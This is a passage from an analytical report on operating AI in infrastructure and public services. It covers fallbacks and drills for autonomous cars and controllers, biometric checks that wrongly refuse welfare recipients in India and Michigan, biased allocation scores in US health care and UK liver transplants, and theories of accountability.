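Besides switching at a physical limit, an operator can withdraw the AI when its inputs leave the range of its training data, such as a temperature lower than any in the record, or when a CUSUM chart shows that its errors have grown. Where people are the fallback, the length of their queue is a good trigger. The 20 remote staff clear ten requests a minute, so the company could start taking cars off the road when 20 requests are waiting and the delay has reached two minutes. In their joint guidance, CISA and its partners ask operators to set thresholds of this kind, and a threshold is much easier to defend if the operator chose it before the emergency.

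### When switching causes harm

Switching to the fallback can itself cause an accident. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the explanation quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a diagnostic check could mistake a tiny rounding difference for a mismatch in the car's location. The check wrongly shut down the driving system, which left nothing in control that could steer, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

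Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most faults, but a normally safe action can also be wrong in some circumstances. In October 2023, a driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved again and dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise later said in its recall notice that the software had tried to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was.

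Water companies face a milder version of this problem. If one fault makes the simple controllers at 200 pumping stations take over in the same second and start every pump, the pressure surge could burst pipes. Starting the pumps one after another avoids this, but the threshold has to allow for the extra time.

A more sensitive monitor is not always safer, because switching carries some risk. The controller from the section on rare events sends a dangerous command about once in 10,000 hours, or 0.88 times a year. A monitor that stops 99% of these commands misses 0.009 a year. If it checks every five minutes and triggers falsely once in 10,000 checks, it causes about ten unnecessary switches a year. If one switch in 1,000 bursts a pipe, that adds 0.01 bursts a year, slightly more than the number of dangerous commands it misses. The total of bursts and missed commands is still about 45 times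 lower than the number of dangerous commands without the monitor. But a more sensitive setting that halved the missed commands and doubled the false triggers would raise that total by a third.

### Why an unused fallback decays

A fallback can fail because people forget procedures or batteries lose charge. It can also become obsolete when the rest of the service changes, even if the fallback itself hasn't. For example, a simple controller tuned for old pumps may overshoot with new ones. Waymo said it had introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. There had also been a warning during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when, according to the city, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the company's hotline without an effective response.

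Bainbridge suggests letting staff control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or training them on a simulator where manual control isn't feasible. A basic simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but staff need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also include general strategies for working out what is wrong. Bainbridge thinks the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their staff get the least practice with real failures.

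Operators can test whether these measures have worked by running unannounced drills without the AI. The operator tells staff that drills will happen but not when, because an announced drill mostly tests a prepared team. The operator withdraws the AI at a time of low demand and keeps someone ready to stop the exercise. Some drills should happen at night or at weekends, with whoever is on duty. A few successes don't prove much, since ten drills without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

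San Francisco wants regulators to require exercises of this kind, starting with tabletop exercises and adding road exercises where a city asks for them, with requirements that increase with fleet size. These exercises could use the time limits in California's April 2026 rules as targets. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The 31 hotline calls in December lasted an average of five minutes each. An exercise with many cars would show that a car boxed in by other stalled cars will not leave within two minutes, whatever instruction it receives.

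### What to measure

In each drill and each real takeover, the operator should record when the fault began, when someone noticed it, when the fallback had control and when harm would have started. Subtracting the third time from the fourth gives the time to spare. The operator should also compare the service outcome during the drill with the pre-AI baseline. If staff once restored a district's water in 40 minutes and now need 70, the fallback has become slower, even though every drill succeeded.

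The quality of overrides needs two figures, the share of wrong outputs that staff reject and the share of right ones that they reject by mistake. Suppose an audit of 1,000 recommendations finds this:

| | Staff accepted | Staff rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong recommendations | 8 | 12 |
| 980 right recommendations | 962 | 18 |

Staff caught 60% of the errors but also rejected 18 good recommendations, so the service ended up with 26 bad decisions, compared with 20 if nobody had intervened. Oversight is still worthwhile here if a wrong recommendation does much more damage than a rejected good one. If there are too few errors to count, an operator can plant false outputs, but it is better to do this in the simulator than in the live system. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the failure rate because staff will stop trusting the machine.

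Whether any of this appears in the records can depend on how a failure is defined. California's new rules require driverless car companies to report how many minutes a car was immobilised in a traffic lane and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, but a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, in person or remotely. Of the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco power cut, about 1,530 ended with the car driving on by itself. The new reports would leave these out, even if a stopped car had delayed an ambulance for a long time. The Public Utilities Commission's separate two-minute measure includes them, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its regular reports of those figures.

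## AI that decides who gets access

Face and fingerprint checks control who enters a building or collects a food ration. Login systems score each attempt by device, location and time, and block those that look risky. Banks and benefits agencies freeze accounts or payments when software flags possible fraud. When one of these systems wrongly turns someone away, that person may never appear in the service's figures, so the error can leave little record.

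### One threshold, two errors

A false acceptance admits someone the service should refuse, and a false rejection refuses someone entitled to use it. Most AI systems that control access calculate a score and compare it with a threshold. In a face check, the score measures how closely a new picture matches a stored one. NIST notes that as the operator raises the threshold, false matches fall towards zero and the share of genuine users who fail rises towards 100%.

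Suppose that in a year a hospital's staff make 100,000 attempts to pass a face check and outsiders make 1,000.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | Outsiders admitted | False rejection rate | Staff attempts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1% | 10 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 70 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.5% | 500 |
| 80 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 3% | 3,000 |

Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 keeps out 0.9 more outsiders a year but turns staff away 2,500 more times. That is worthwhile only if admitting one outsider does nearly 2,800 times as much harm as turning away a staff member once. The difference in harm might be that large at a drug storeroom, but is unlikely to be at a canteen.

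The 2025 edition of the US digital identity guidelines lowered the permitted false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* says the change reflects better technology. A hospital that met the new limit by raising the threshold on its old software would refuse its own staff six times as often.

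### The same rate, but different people

Suppose a fingerprint check has a false rejection rate of 0.5% per try and allows three tries. If the errors are independent, the chance of failing all three is 0.005 × 0.005 × 0.005, or about one in eight million. If the same people fail every time, 5,000 in every million people can never get in. An operator can't distinguish these cases from the average rate, because 0.5% of first tries fail in both.

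Real failures probably fall in between. In the middle row below, 10,000 manual workers with worn fingerprints fail 40% of their tries, and everyone else fails 0.1% of theirs.

| Who fails, per million users | First tries that fail | Share of those who also fail the second try | People who fail all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.125 |
| Mostly 10,000 manual workers | 4,990 | 32% | 640 |
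| The same 5,000 people every time | 5,000 | 100% | 5,000 |

An operator can look for repeated exclusion by checking how often people who fail once fail again. This requires logs that link each try to a person, for instance through the card or number they presented. The operator also needs to know whether a vendor's error rate applies to single comparisons or whole transactions. NIST explains that the international standard uses "false non-match rate" for single comparisons and reserves "false reject rate" for a whole transaction, which may include several tries. If errors were independent, a system that wrongly rejected 0.5% of people after three tries would be far worse than one that failed 0.5% of the time on each try.

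Allowing more tries also raises an impostor's chance of passing. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 on each try, it rises to about 3 in 1,000 over three independent tries.

### Why wrongful refusals are hard to see

A ration shop records what it hands out, so if the machine refuses a customer, there may be no transaction for an auditor to examine. The customer may also be unable to complain if the complaint form is behind the same login. Even the operator may see nothing wrong, as when Cloudflare's older software gave every visitor the score of a bot.

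Lower spending can also look like fraud prevented. Suppose a programme gives a million registered recipients $10 worth of food each a month. After it introduces a face check, 30,000 recipients stop collecting and spending falls by $300,000 a month. The accounts look the same whether those 30,000 were invented names or hungry people whose faces didn't match. To find out, the programme could try to visit a random 300 of them. If 100 turned out to be real and entitled, it would have wrongly cut off about 10,000 people.

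India's food ration system has this problem on a huge scale. Joseph (2026), in *Modernisation of Public Distribution System*, summarises a report in which a parliamentary committee says that removing 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025 improved targeting. The committee also lists 22 million inactive cards under "suspect beneficiaries", and reports that fingerprint and similar checks often fail for elderly people and manual labourers. A household's card would also be inactive if the household gave up after repeated failed checks.

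The government's concern about fraud is still reasonable, because a service that wrongly refuses eligible people can also give benefits to ineligible ones. An audit in the state of Odisha found 2,487 cases in which dead beneficiaries had apparently received rations, according to The New Indian Express' *2.4K ‘dead’ workers use Aadhaar to get PDS benefits in Odisha* (2026).

### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand

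The best evidence on this trade-off comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India where shops sell subsidised grain to households with ration cards. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines the introduction of fingerprint checks there. The checks used Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which is linked to a person's fingerprints and photograph. The state randomly chose which of 132 sub-districts, together home to about 15 million beneficiaries, would get the checks first, so the researchers could compare those sub-districts with the rest.

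The checks alone did not reduce leakage (grain that never reaches the people it is for), and they slightly raised the average household's cost of collecting rations. Among households that had not already registered an Aadhaar number with the programme, benefits fell by 10%.

The state then began using the machines' sales records to decide how much grain to send. It sent less to any shop that, according to the records, should have had grain left over. Leakage fell sharply, but households also received less. A shopkeeper who had already sold the surplus on the side could not make up the difference. Between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

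In Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors object that summaries of the study made it seem that an experiment had shown fingerprint checks reduced leakage. They are right that the random comparison found no such effect. Leakage fell with the later change in deliveries, and the evidence for that is a weaker comparison over time. Their objection does not affect the finding of a 10% loss.

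Some refusals came from equipment, network or server failures rather than fingerprint mismatches. *Aadhaar biometrics and the PDS in Jharkhand* points out that a check succeeds only if the shop's machine, the fingerprint reader, the internet connection and the remote servers all work at once. It found considerable failure rates even in Ranchi, a district with relatively good conditions. If each of the four worked 97% of the time, independently of the others, about one check in nine would fail even with perfect fingerprint matching.

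### Face recognition in Indian nutrition services

In July 2025 India's Ministry of Women and Child Development made face recognition compulsory for take-home rations, which village centres give to pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children. An app uses machine learning to compare a live picture with the person's Aadhaar photograph. PIB, the government's press office, says Aadhaar-based verification prevents leakage and removes invented names.

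For *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India*, Rizwan (2026) interviewed more than 15 workers who run the centres, along with women they had turned away. One woman, aged 26, no longer resembled the photograph taken when she was 18. Another was nine months pregnant and anaemic, and had received no rations for four months. She expected her face to change again after the birth. Trying again the next day does little for either woman, because the cause of the failure remains.

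The official figures look much better. The share of beneficiaries who had completed the identity and face checks rose from 70.82% in July 2025 to 97.87% in June 2026, according to Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir*. That left 932,322 people unmatched. Rates ranged from 99.94% in Karnataka to 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh. South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that the ministry gave no number when members of parliament asked how many people had gone without food because of the checks. Some of the unmatched people may have received rations another way.

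A match rate can also rise because people the app doesn't recognise are removed from the list. If a centre has 100 women and the app recognises 90, deleting eight of the other ten raises the rate from 90% to 97.8%. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to remove at least three or four such women per centre and add others who could pass. One supervisor wrote in a message that future supplies would depend on the number of people authenticated. These accounts come from a few places, so they aren't enough to estimate how much of the national increase came from deletions.

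Rizwan's broader claim that the system had "locked out" nearly half of those eligible by the end of 2025 goes too far. It rests on a ministry figure that 52.7% had received rations through face recognition. Some of the others may have received none because their centre had no food, as happened for two months at many centres in Jharkhand. The percentage also doesn't match the numbers behind it, since 27.9 million out of 47.3 million is 59%.

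The ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the system on pregnant women before launch or how much fraud it has stopped. A researcher who examined the app found Google software that detects faces, but Google told Rizwan that this software can't identify individuals. Outsiders therefore don't know which software matches the faces or how often it fails.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

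Between October 2013 and August 2015, a computer system called MiDAS decided whether thousands of people in Michigan had committed unemployment benefit fraud. It often appears in lists of AI failures, but it made these decisions with fixed rules, not machine learning. U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* calls it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and describes how it worked:

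1. The software looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and what claimants had said.
2. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If no reply came, it recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even from people who said they had made no false statement on purpose.
4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. If the person didn't pay, the state could take tax refunds and wages.

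Many discrepancies came from averaging quarterly wages. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer reported $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so the person seems to have hidden eight weeks of earnings. The agency had averaged quarterly wages in 72% of the findings it reversed in a partial review, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

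The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an early review of some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. It is the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not the share of all claims. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for people who had not appealed:

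| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud, so the system had often identified a real debt but wrongly treated it as fraud, which carried the penalty. The lower figure for investigators may mean they caught errors or got stronger cases. The court found that staff could use the same rules as the computer, which would limit how much they could correct.

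Michigan Public (2015) reported in August 2015 that officials claimed MiDAS was saving money and rooting out fraud. The agency switched off automatic fraud findings that same month. Wrongful penalties would have made the system look successful, because they brought in money. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that people meanwhile lost homes and went bankrupt. About 3,000 of them won a $20 million settlement in January 2024.

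### Failing open or failing closed

When a check stops working, a system that fails open lets everyone through, and one that fails closed lets no one through. The better choice depends on how quickly wrongly admitting or refusing people does harm, and whether anyone can undo that harm.

A hospital door into an emergency ward should usually fail open, because a two-minute delay for a doctor could lead to a death, and staff inside can challenge a stranger. The drug store should fail closed, and a named member of staff should hold a metal key. Every door on an escape route has to open from the inside, regardless of the face check.

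If the access check fails, a control-room login should stay closed to outsiders, because an intruder could cut off a whole region. But staff may need to log in during the same emergency that disabled the check. The operator can keep a sealed emergency password on site that works without the network and sets off an alarm when someone uses it. This password must not depend on the sign-on system that failed. Staff who are already logged in at the site should stay logged in.

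Benefit payments should normally fail open, meaning that the agency still pays people when the eligibility check isn't working. Suppose this happens on a day when 10,000 people are due $200 each, and 100 of them are not entitled to it. Paying everyone would result in $20,000 of wrong payments, some of which the agency could recover. If the agency paid no one, 9,900 entitled people would go without money, and paying them later wouldn't undo an eviction. Because failing open gives criminals a reason to break the check, the agency should limit the exception to one payment and review it afterwards.

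A plan for outages doesn't help someone whose face never matches. India's ministry lets workers match faces offline where the internet is poor, but a match that fails because the photograph is old would also fail offline. An operator could treat a person's third failed match like an outage and provide the service until someone has looked at the case.

### What a refused person needs

Someone who is refused access can't challenge a decision they don't know about, so the operator has to give notice and check that it arrived. One Michigan claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved, and the agency's letters came back undelivered while it was taking her tax refunds and wages. She accepted that she should have updated her address. But a returned letter proves that notice has failed, and the agency could have paused collection until it had reached her.

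The notice should give a reason specific enough to act on. A woman who reads "Face not matched" can't tell whether to find better light or replace her photograph. In its notices, Michigan's agency explained why it thought it had overpaid someone, but not why it thought the person had lied.

People also need a way to get access without the AI. Since February 2026, pregnant and nursing women in India have been able to use other documents, such as a voter card or bank passbook, if a supervisor approves. This is an improvement, but some workers say supervisors are pressing them to complete 100% of face checks, so someone without that target should handle the exceptions.

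The deadline for restoring access should fall before the refusal does harm. A month's wait may be tolerable for a library card, but not for food in late pregnancy. If the operator can't decide in time, it should provide the service while it investigates.

Who bears the burden of proof should depend on what is at stake. Someone who wants to log in to a power grid's controls should have to prove their identity. An agency that accuses a claimant of fraud should have to prove it, because the person can lose their income and the agency has the records. Michigan instead treated claimants who didn't respond as guilty, though the state later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies found by a computer.

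The burden includes the cost of correcting errors. Anna, a 59-year-old nutrition worker in Jharkhand, told Rizwan that she spends nearly 1,000 of her 10,500 rupees a month taking people to an office 12 kilometres away, where the phone signal is strong enough for the check.

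## AI that decides who gets how much

A person can pass every access check and still receive too little. When there isn't enough power, water or care for everyone, an operator has to rank people or divide the supply between places, and giving one too much leaves another short.

### Three places where a share can go wrong

Most of these systems predict a number for each person or place, treat it as a measure of need, and apply a rule that turns the numbers into shares. Suppose a water company uses a model to predict how much water each village will use in a drought, then sends tankers to the villages with the highest figures. This could go wrong in three ways:

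1. **The prediction:** The model predicts 40,000 litres a day for a village that will use 60,000.
2. **The stand-in:** The model correctly predicts that a village will use 40,000 litres, but residents use so little only because their water pressure is poor. They need 60,000.
3. **The rule:** Every figure is right, but the company serves the largest villages first and runs out before it reaches the small ones.

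A more accurate model would fix only the wrong prediction. Accuracy scores have the same limit, because they measure how closely predicted water use matches actual use. They don't measure need or how the company divides the water.

A rule can cause trouble even when it involves no prediction. The UK used to place children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families objected that children were waiting five times longer than adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs, announced that it would give children much higher priority.

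### Health spending as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

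The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on them than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore ranked them as less needy. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the percentage of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

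*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. A hospital that checked predicted spending against actual spending would have found nothing wrong. More data might not have helped either. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when a model learns from a biased stand-in for need, extra information can make it worse at finding the people in need, because it gets better at predicting the stand-in.

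Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost. The new version reduced the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score by 84%. The original finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But any operator that measures need by past spending, use or complaints could make the same mistake.

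### The UK liver score

Since March 2018, the UK has used a national score to allocate livers from donors who died of brain injuries, about half of all livers from deceased donors. The score comes from conventional statistical models, at the simple end of what people call AI. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor:

score = predicted survival with this liver − predicted survival without a transplant

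The models count survival only up to five years. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, and doctors at the transplant centre decide whether to accept it.

The five-year limit puts younger patients at a disadvantage. Suppose a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live one year without and 12 with. The transplant would add 32 years to the younger patient's life and 11 to the older patient's. But if only the first five years count, the younger patient gains two years and the older one gains four, so the older patient gets the liver.

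Modelling based on patients assessed in Edinburgh shows the size of the effect. These are medians, so the rows don't subtract exactly:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UK scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Score | 706 | 1,317 |

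The two groups were equally ill by the standard measure and had almost the same predicted survival after a transplant. Nearly all of the gap in scores comes from how soon the models predict patients will die without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, conclude that the score mostly measures that risk, although its supporters had promoted it as also accounting for survival after a transplant. They report that in 2015 a patient group warned about the five-year limit, and that the developers had chosen five years because longer records were not readily available.

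Younger patients already waited longer for a liver before the score was introduced. According to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, those aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 more than patients over 60. The gap has since roughly quadrupled to 156 days, which differs from the fourfold wait in the headline.

NHS Blood and Transplant replied that its priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list. The president of the British Transplantation Society added that helping one group would inevitably disadvantage another. In a reply that Narayanan and colleagues published, the health service said that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. These figures disprove a consultant's claim, quoted in the Financial Times, that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority.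 But they don't show how long those patients waited or how many others their age did not get a liver.

The early evidence on deaths is more favourable to the score. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. Later results are mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that between 6% and 12% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10–11% before the scheme. The UK also moved from regional to national allocation when it introduced the score, which may explain some of the early fall in deaths.

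*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023) showed that the models also wrongly predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues think this happened because the developers used different data to build separate models for patients with and without cancer. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022.

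Software can also alter shares when nobody has changed the policy. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes also introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which affected how many patients appeared in the rankings. Staff removed it eight days later.

A review of the scheme has since recommended a redesign. The draft proposed a score based on need that would not use age as an unadjusted factor, according to *NLOS*, a September 2025 response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and implementation would follow. In the Edinburgh figures, ranking patients by severity alone would remove most of the difference between age groups. However, the sickest patients may not live as long after a transplant, so the NHS could prevent more deaths on the waiting list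 but gain fewer years of life from the livers.

### Equal need, unequal reports

Stand-ins can mislead operators outside health care too. Suppose a storm causes 600 outages in each of two districts, East and West, and each needs 80 emergency generators. East reports every outage, but West reports only 300, perhaps because its mobile network is down. The operator has 100 generators and shares them according to reports:

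East's share = 100 × 600 ÷ (600 + 300) = 67

West gets the other 33, which leaves East 13 generators short and West 47 short. An even split would have left each district 30 short. The total shortage is 60 either way, so the operator can't see the imbalance in its overall figures.

If the operator bases the next division on how many generators each district used, the records show 67 for East and 33 for West, so West again gets a third. The same kind of feedback loop can distort a retrained forecast. The gap widens if crews record outages only where they have generators, because East then has twice as many generators and twice the reporting rate, and so produces four times as many records. The next split is 80 to 20, and the one after that is 89 to 11.

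The operator can correct for this by estimating how many outages go unreported. For example, it could contact 200 randomly chosen West households whose meters show they lost power. If 100 of them had reported it, the reporting rate is about 50%, and dividing West's 300 reports by 0.5 gives about 600 outages. With a sample of that size, West's fair share could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 54 generators, but any number in that range is far better than the 33 based on uncorrected reports.

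The liver score also depends on regular reports from transplant centres. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* says centres have to send accurate and regular updates so that scores reflect each patient's latest condition. If a centre reports late, a patient who has become sicker may keep an old, lower score.

### Why the average can improve while one group always waits

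An AI allocator can do what its operator asked and still make the same people bear every shortage. Suppose a storm causes ten faults in a city, each cutting off 500 customers, and ten in villages, each cutting off 50. Crews can repair ten faults a day. They used to repair faults in the order people reported them, so they fixed about five of each on the first day. An AI scheduler that minimises the number of customers who wait for a second day would send crews to all ten city faults first, and would leave the villages until the second day after every storm like this one.

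| First day's repairs | City customers still waiting | Village customers still waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five city, five village | 2,500 of 5,000 | 250 of 500 | 2,750 |
| Ten city (AI schedule) | 0 of 5,000 | 500 of 500 | 500 |
| Eight city, two village | 1,000 of 5,000 | 400 of 500 | 1,400 |

The AI cuts the total by 82%, but every village customer waits. On a day with ten faults or fewer, crews repair everything and the two groups do equally well, so operators can't see the difference on ordinary days. If the AI uses the same rule in every storm, the villages will always come last.

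The last row shows the effect of protecting the villages by reserving two of the first day's repairs for them. This makes 900 more customers wait than under the AI schedule, but the total is still far lower than before the AI schedule. If the operator rotates those repairs, each village gets an early one in every fifth storm. The AI can calculate how many more customers would wait, but people have to decide whether the protection is worth it.

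A new rule for allocating livers in the United States led to a similar dispute between regions. The rule let donated livers travel further, and its supporters said it would get them to the sickest patients wherever they lived. Carollo (2023) reported that New York and California then gained many transplants, while transplants fell sharply in several Southern and Midwestern states where liver disease kills a larger share of people.

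### What to monitor

An operator should record unmet need, which is what each group or place needed minus what it received. The estimate of need has to come from something other than the measure the allocator uses as a stand-in for need. In the generator example, reports would suggest East needed twice as much as West, so a 67–33 split would look fair.

The operator also has to look for needs that its main measure omits. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the health service to include quality of life in liver allocation. They described problems that a count of deaths on the waiting list would miss, including patients who could not work or sleep and some who had considered suicide.

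Operators should report results during shortages separately, as with other extreme conditions. They can also replay past shortages to see who would have gone without, before the AI goes live and after each change to the rule. Long delays in correcting a rule can cause harm. *Renal transplantation in older adults* reports that under the UK's 2006 kidney allocation scheme, patients from ethnic minorities and those who were hard to match waited disproportionately long. The current scheme, which gives priority to hard-to-match and long-waiting patients, did not start until 2019.

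The number of successful appeals is useful only alongside the total number of appeals. Suppose people in East make 40 appeals and win ten, while people in West make two and win both. West's 100% success rate may mean that only people with very strong cases appeal there, and that many others with good cases don't know they can. The operator could review a random sample of West's cases to find out.

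### Who answers for the division

An operator should be able to name the people who chose the allocator's objective. The British Liver Trust describes three possible aims for liver allocation, and says they can't all have an equal say because each would pick a different person. With invented figures for three patients, they might work like this:

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Gain | Aim that picks this patient |
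|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Need: help the person who would die soonest |
| B | 7 | 15 | 8 | Utility: get the longest use from the liver |
| C | 2 | 12 | 10 | Benefit: add the most years of life |

Data cannot show which aim is right. In November 2014, a UK working group recommended benefit as the aim, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's liver policy.

Someone also has to approve the trade-off, knowing who will lose out. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*, a public record from June 2025, names the director of organ donation and transplantation as the senior person responsible. It also lists which teams write the rules, put them into software, use them and monitor them. This is more than many operators publish, but naming people doesn't ensure that they act. The record lists the risk that software won't keep up with clinical requirements, and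 PSC Support says that some agreed changes to the liver scheme had still not been made after more than five years.

In an emergency, allocation rules may have to change within hours. On 27 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the medical team and the chair of the liver advisory group agreed to let centres consider an offered liver for any of their patients, not only the one selected by the score. The normal rules returned on 9 July. An operator should decide in advance who can make emergency changes and when those changes expire, because otherwise a temporary rule can become permanent without anyone approving it.

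People can't contest a ranking they don't know exists. Narayanan and colleagues report that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old waiting for a liver, discovered the score by accident and that the health service repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand it. The 2025 record says patients can challenge the information used and ask for a person to look at their case. But the review recommended a formal appeals process and a tool for calculating scores, which suggests the existing route was not enough.

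A town that wants to challenge its share of generators would need to see the operator's estimate of its need, the data behind that estimate and the allocation rule. It should also be able to submit its own evidence, such as meter readings. But by the time the town wins its appeal, the operator may have sent every generator elsewhere. Holding back five of the 100 generators until the first appeals are over would let the operator correct a mistake without taking a generator from a district already using it.

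## Accountability: who must answer, and on what evidence

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor that has to explain itself and a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For example, a town can appeal against its share of generators only if someone has a duty to hear the appeal and the power to change the result. A power company's forum might be a regulator, a court, a parliament or a professional body. Publishing a report on its AI makes the company more open, but doesn't make it accountable if nobody can question the report or act on it.

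People use "responsible" to mean several other things. Suppose a grid operator relies on an AI forecast and holds too little reserve, and 10,000 homes lose power in a cold snap.

| Term | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What contributed to the outage? | The forecast, the smaller reserve and the cold |
| Blame | Who did something wrong? | Perhaps the manager who cut the reserve without checking the forecast's record in cold weather |
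| Legal liability | Who has to pay or face a penalty? | It depends on the law and the contracts, and may be nobody |
| Accountability | Who has to explain, and to whom? | The grid operator, to its regulator |

An operator can be accountable for a failure without being to blame, because its explanation may show that it acted reasonably. It can also decide in advance who will have to explain a failure, but nobody can assign blame fairly until the facts are known.

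### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the "problem of many hands" to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a system, none of them may have done enough wrong to explain the harm it causes. One example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and unclear error messages all contributed. Nissenbaum also thought people excuse bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them.

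In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning in service, nobody can fairly be blamed for some of its actions. He reasoned that people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they can know and control what it will do, and that neither the maker nor the user of such a machine can fully do so.

Critics reply that the responsibility gap is avoidable or smaller than it looks. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), Deborah Johnson argues that a gap would come from the arrangements people choose, not from the technology. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that our ordinary ways of holding people to account are flexible enough to cope. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) think there are several gaps, including one in culpability and one in public accountability, which need different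 remedies.

For infrastructure, the critics have the better case. If a model makes an unforeseeable error once in 10,000 outputs and produces 50,000 outputs a year, nobody can predict which will be wrong, but the operator can expect about five errors. The operator can be asked why it accepted that many and what it did to limit the damage. Matthias's argument still counts against punishing an employee for one of them.

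### Does approving an output make someone responsible?

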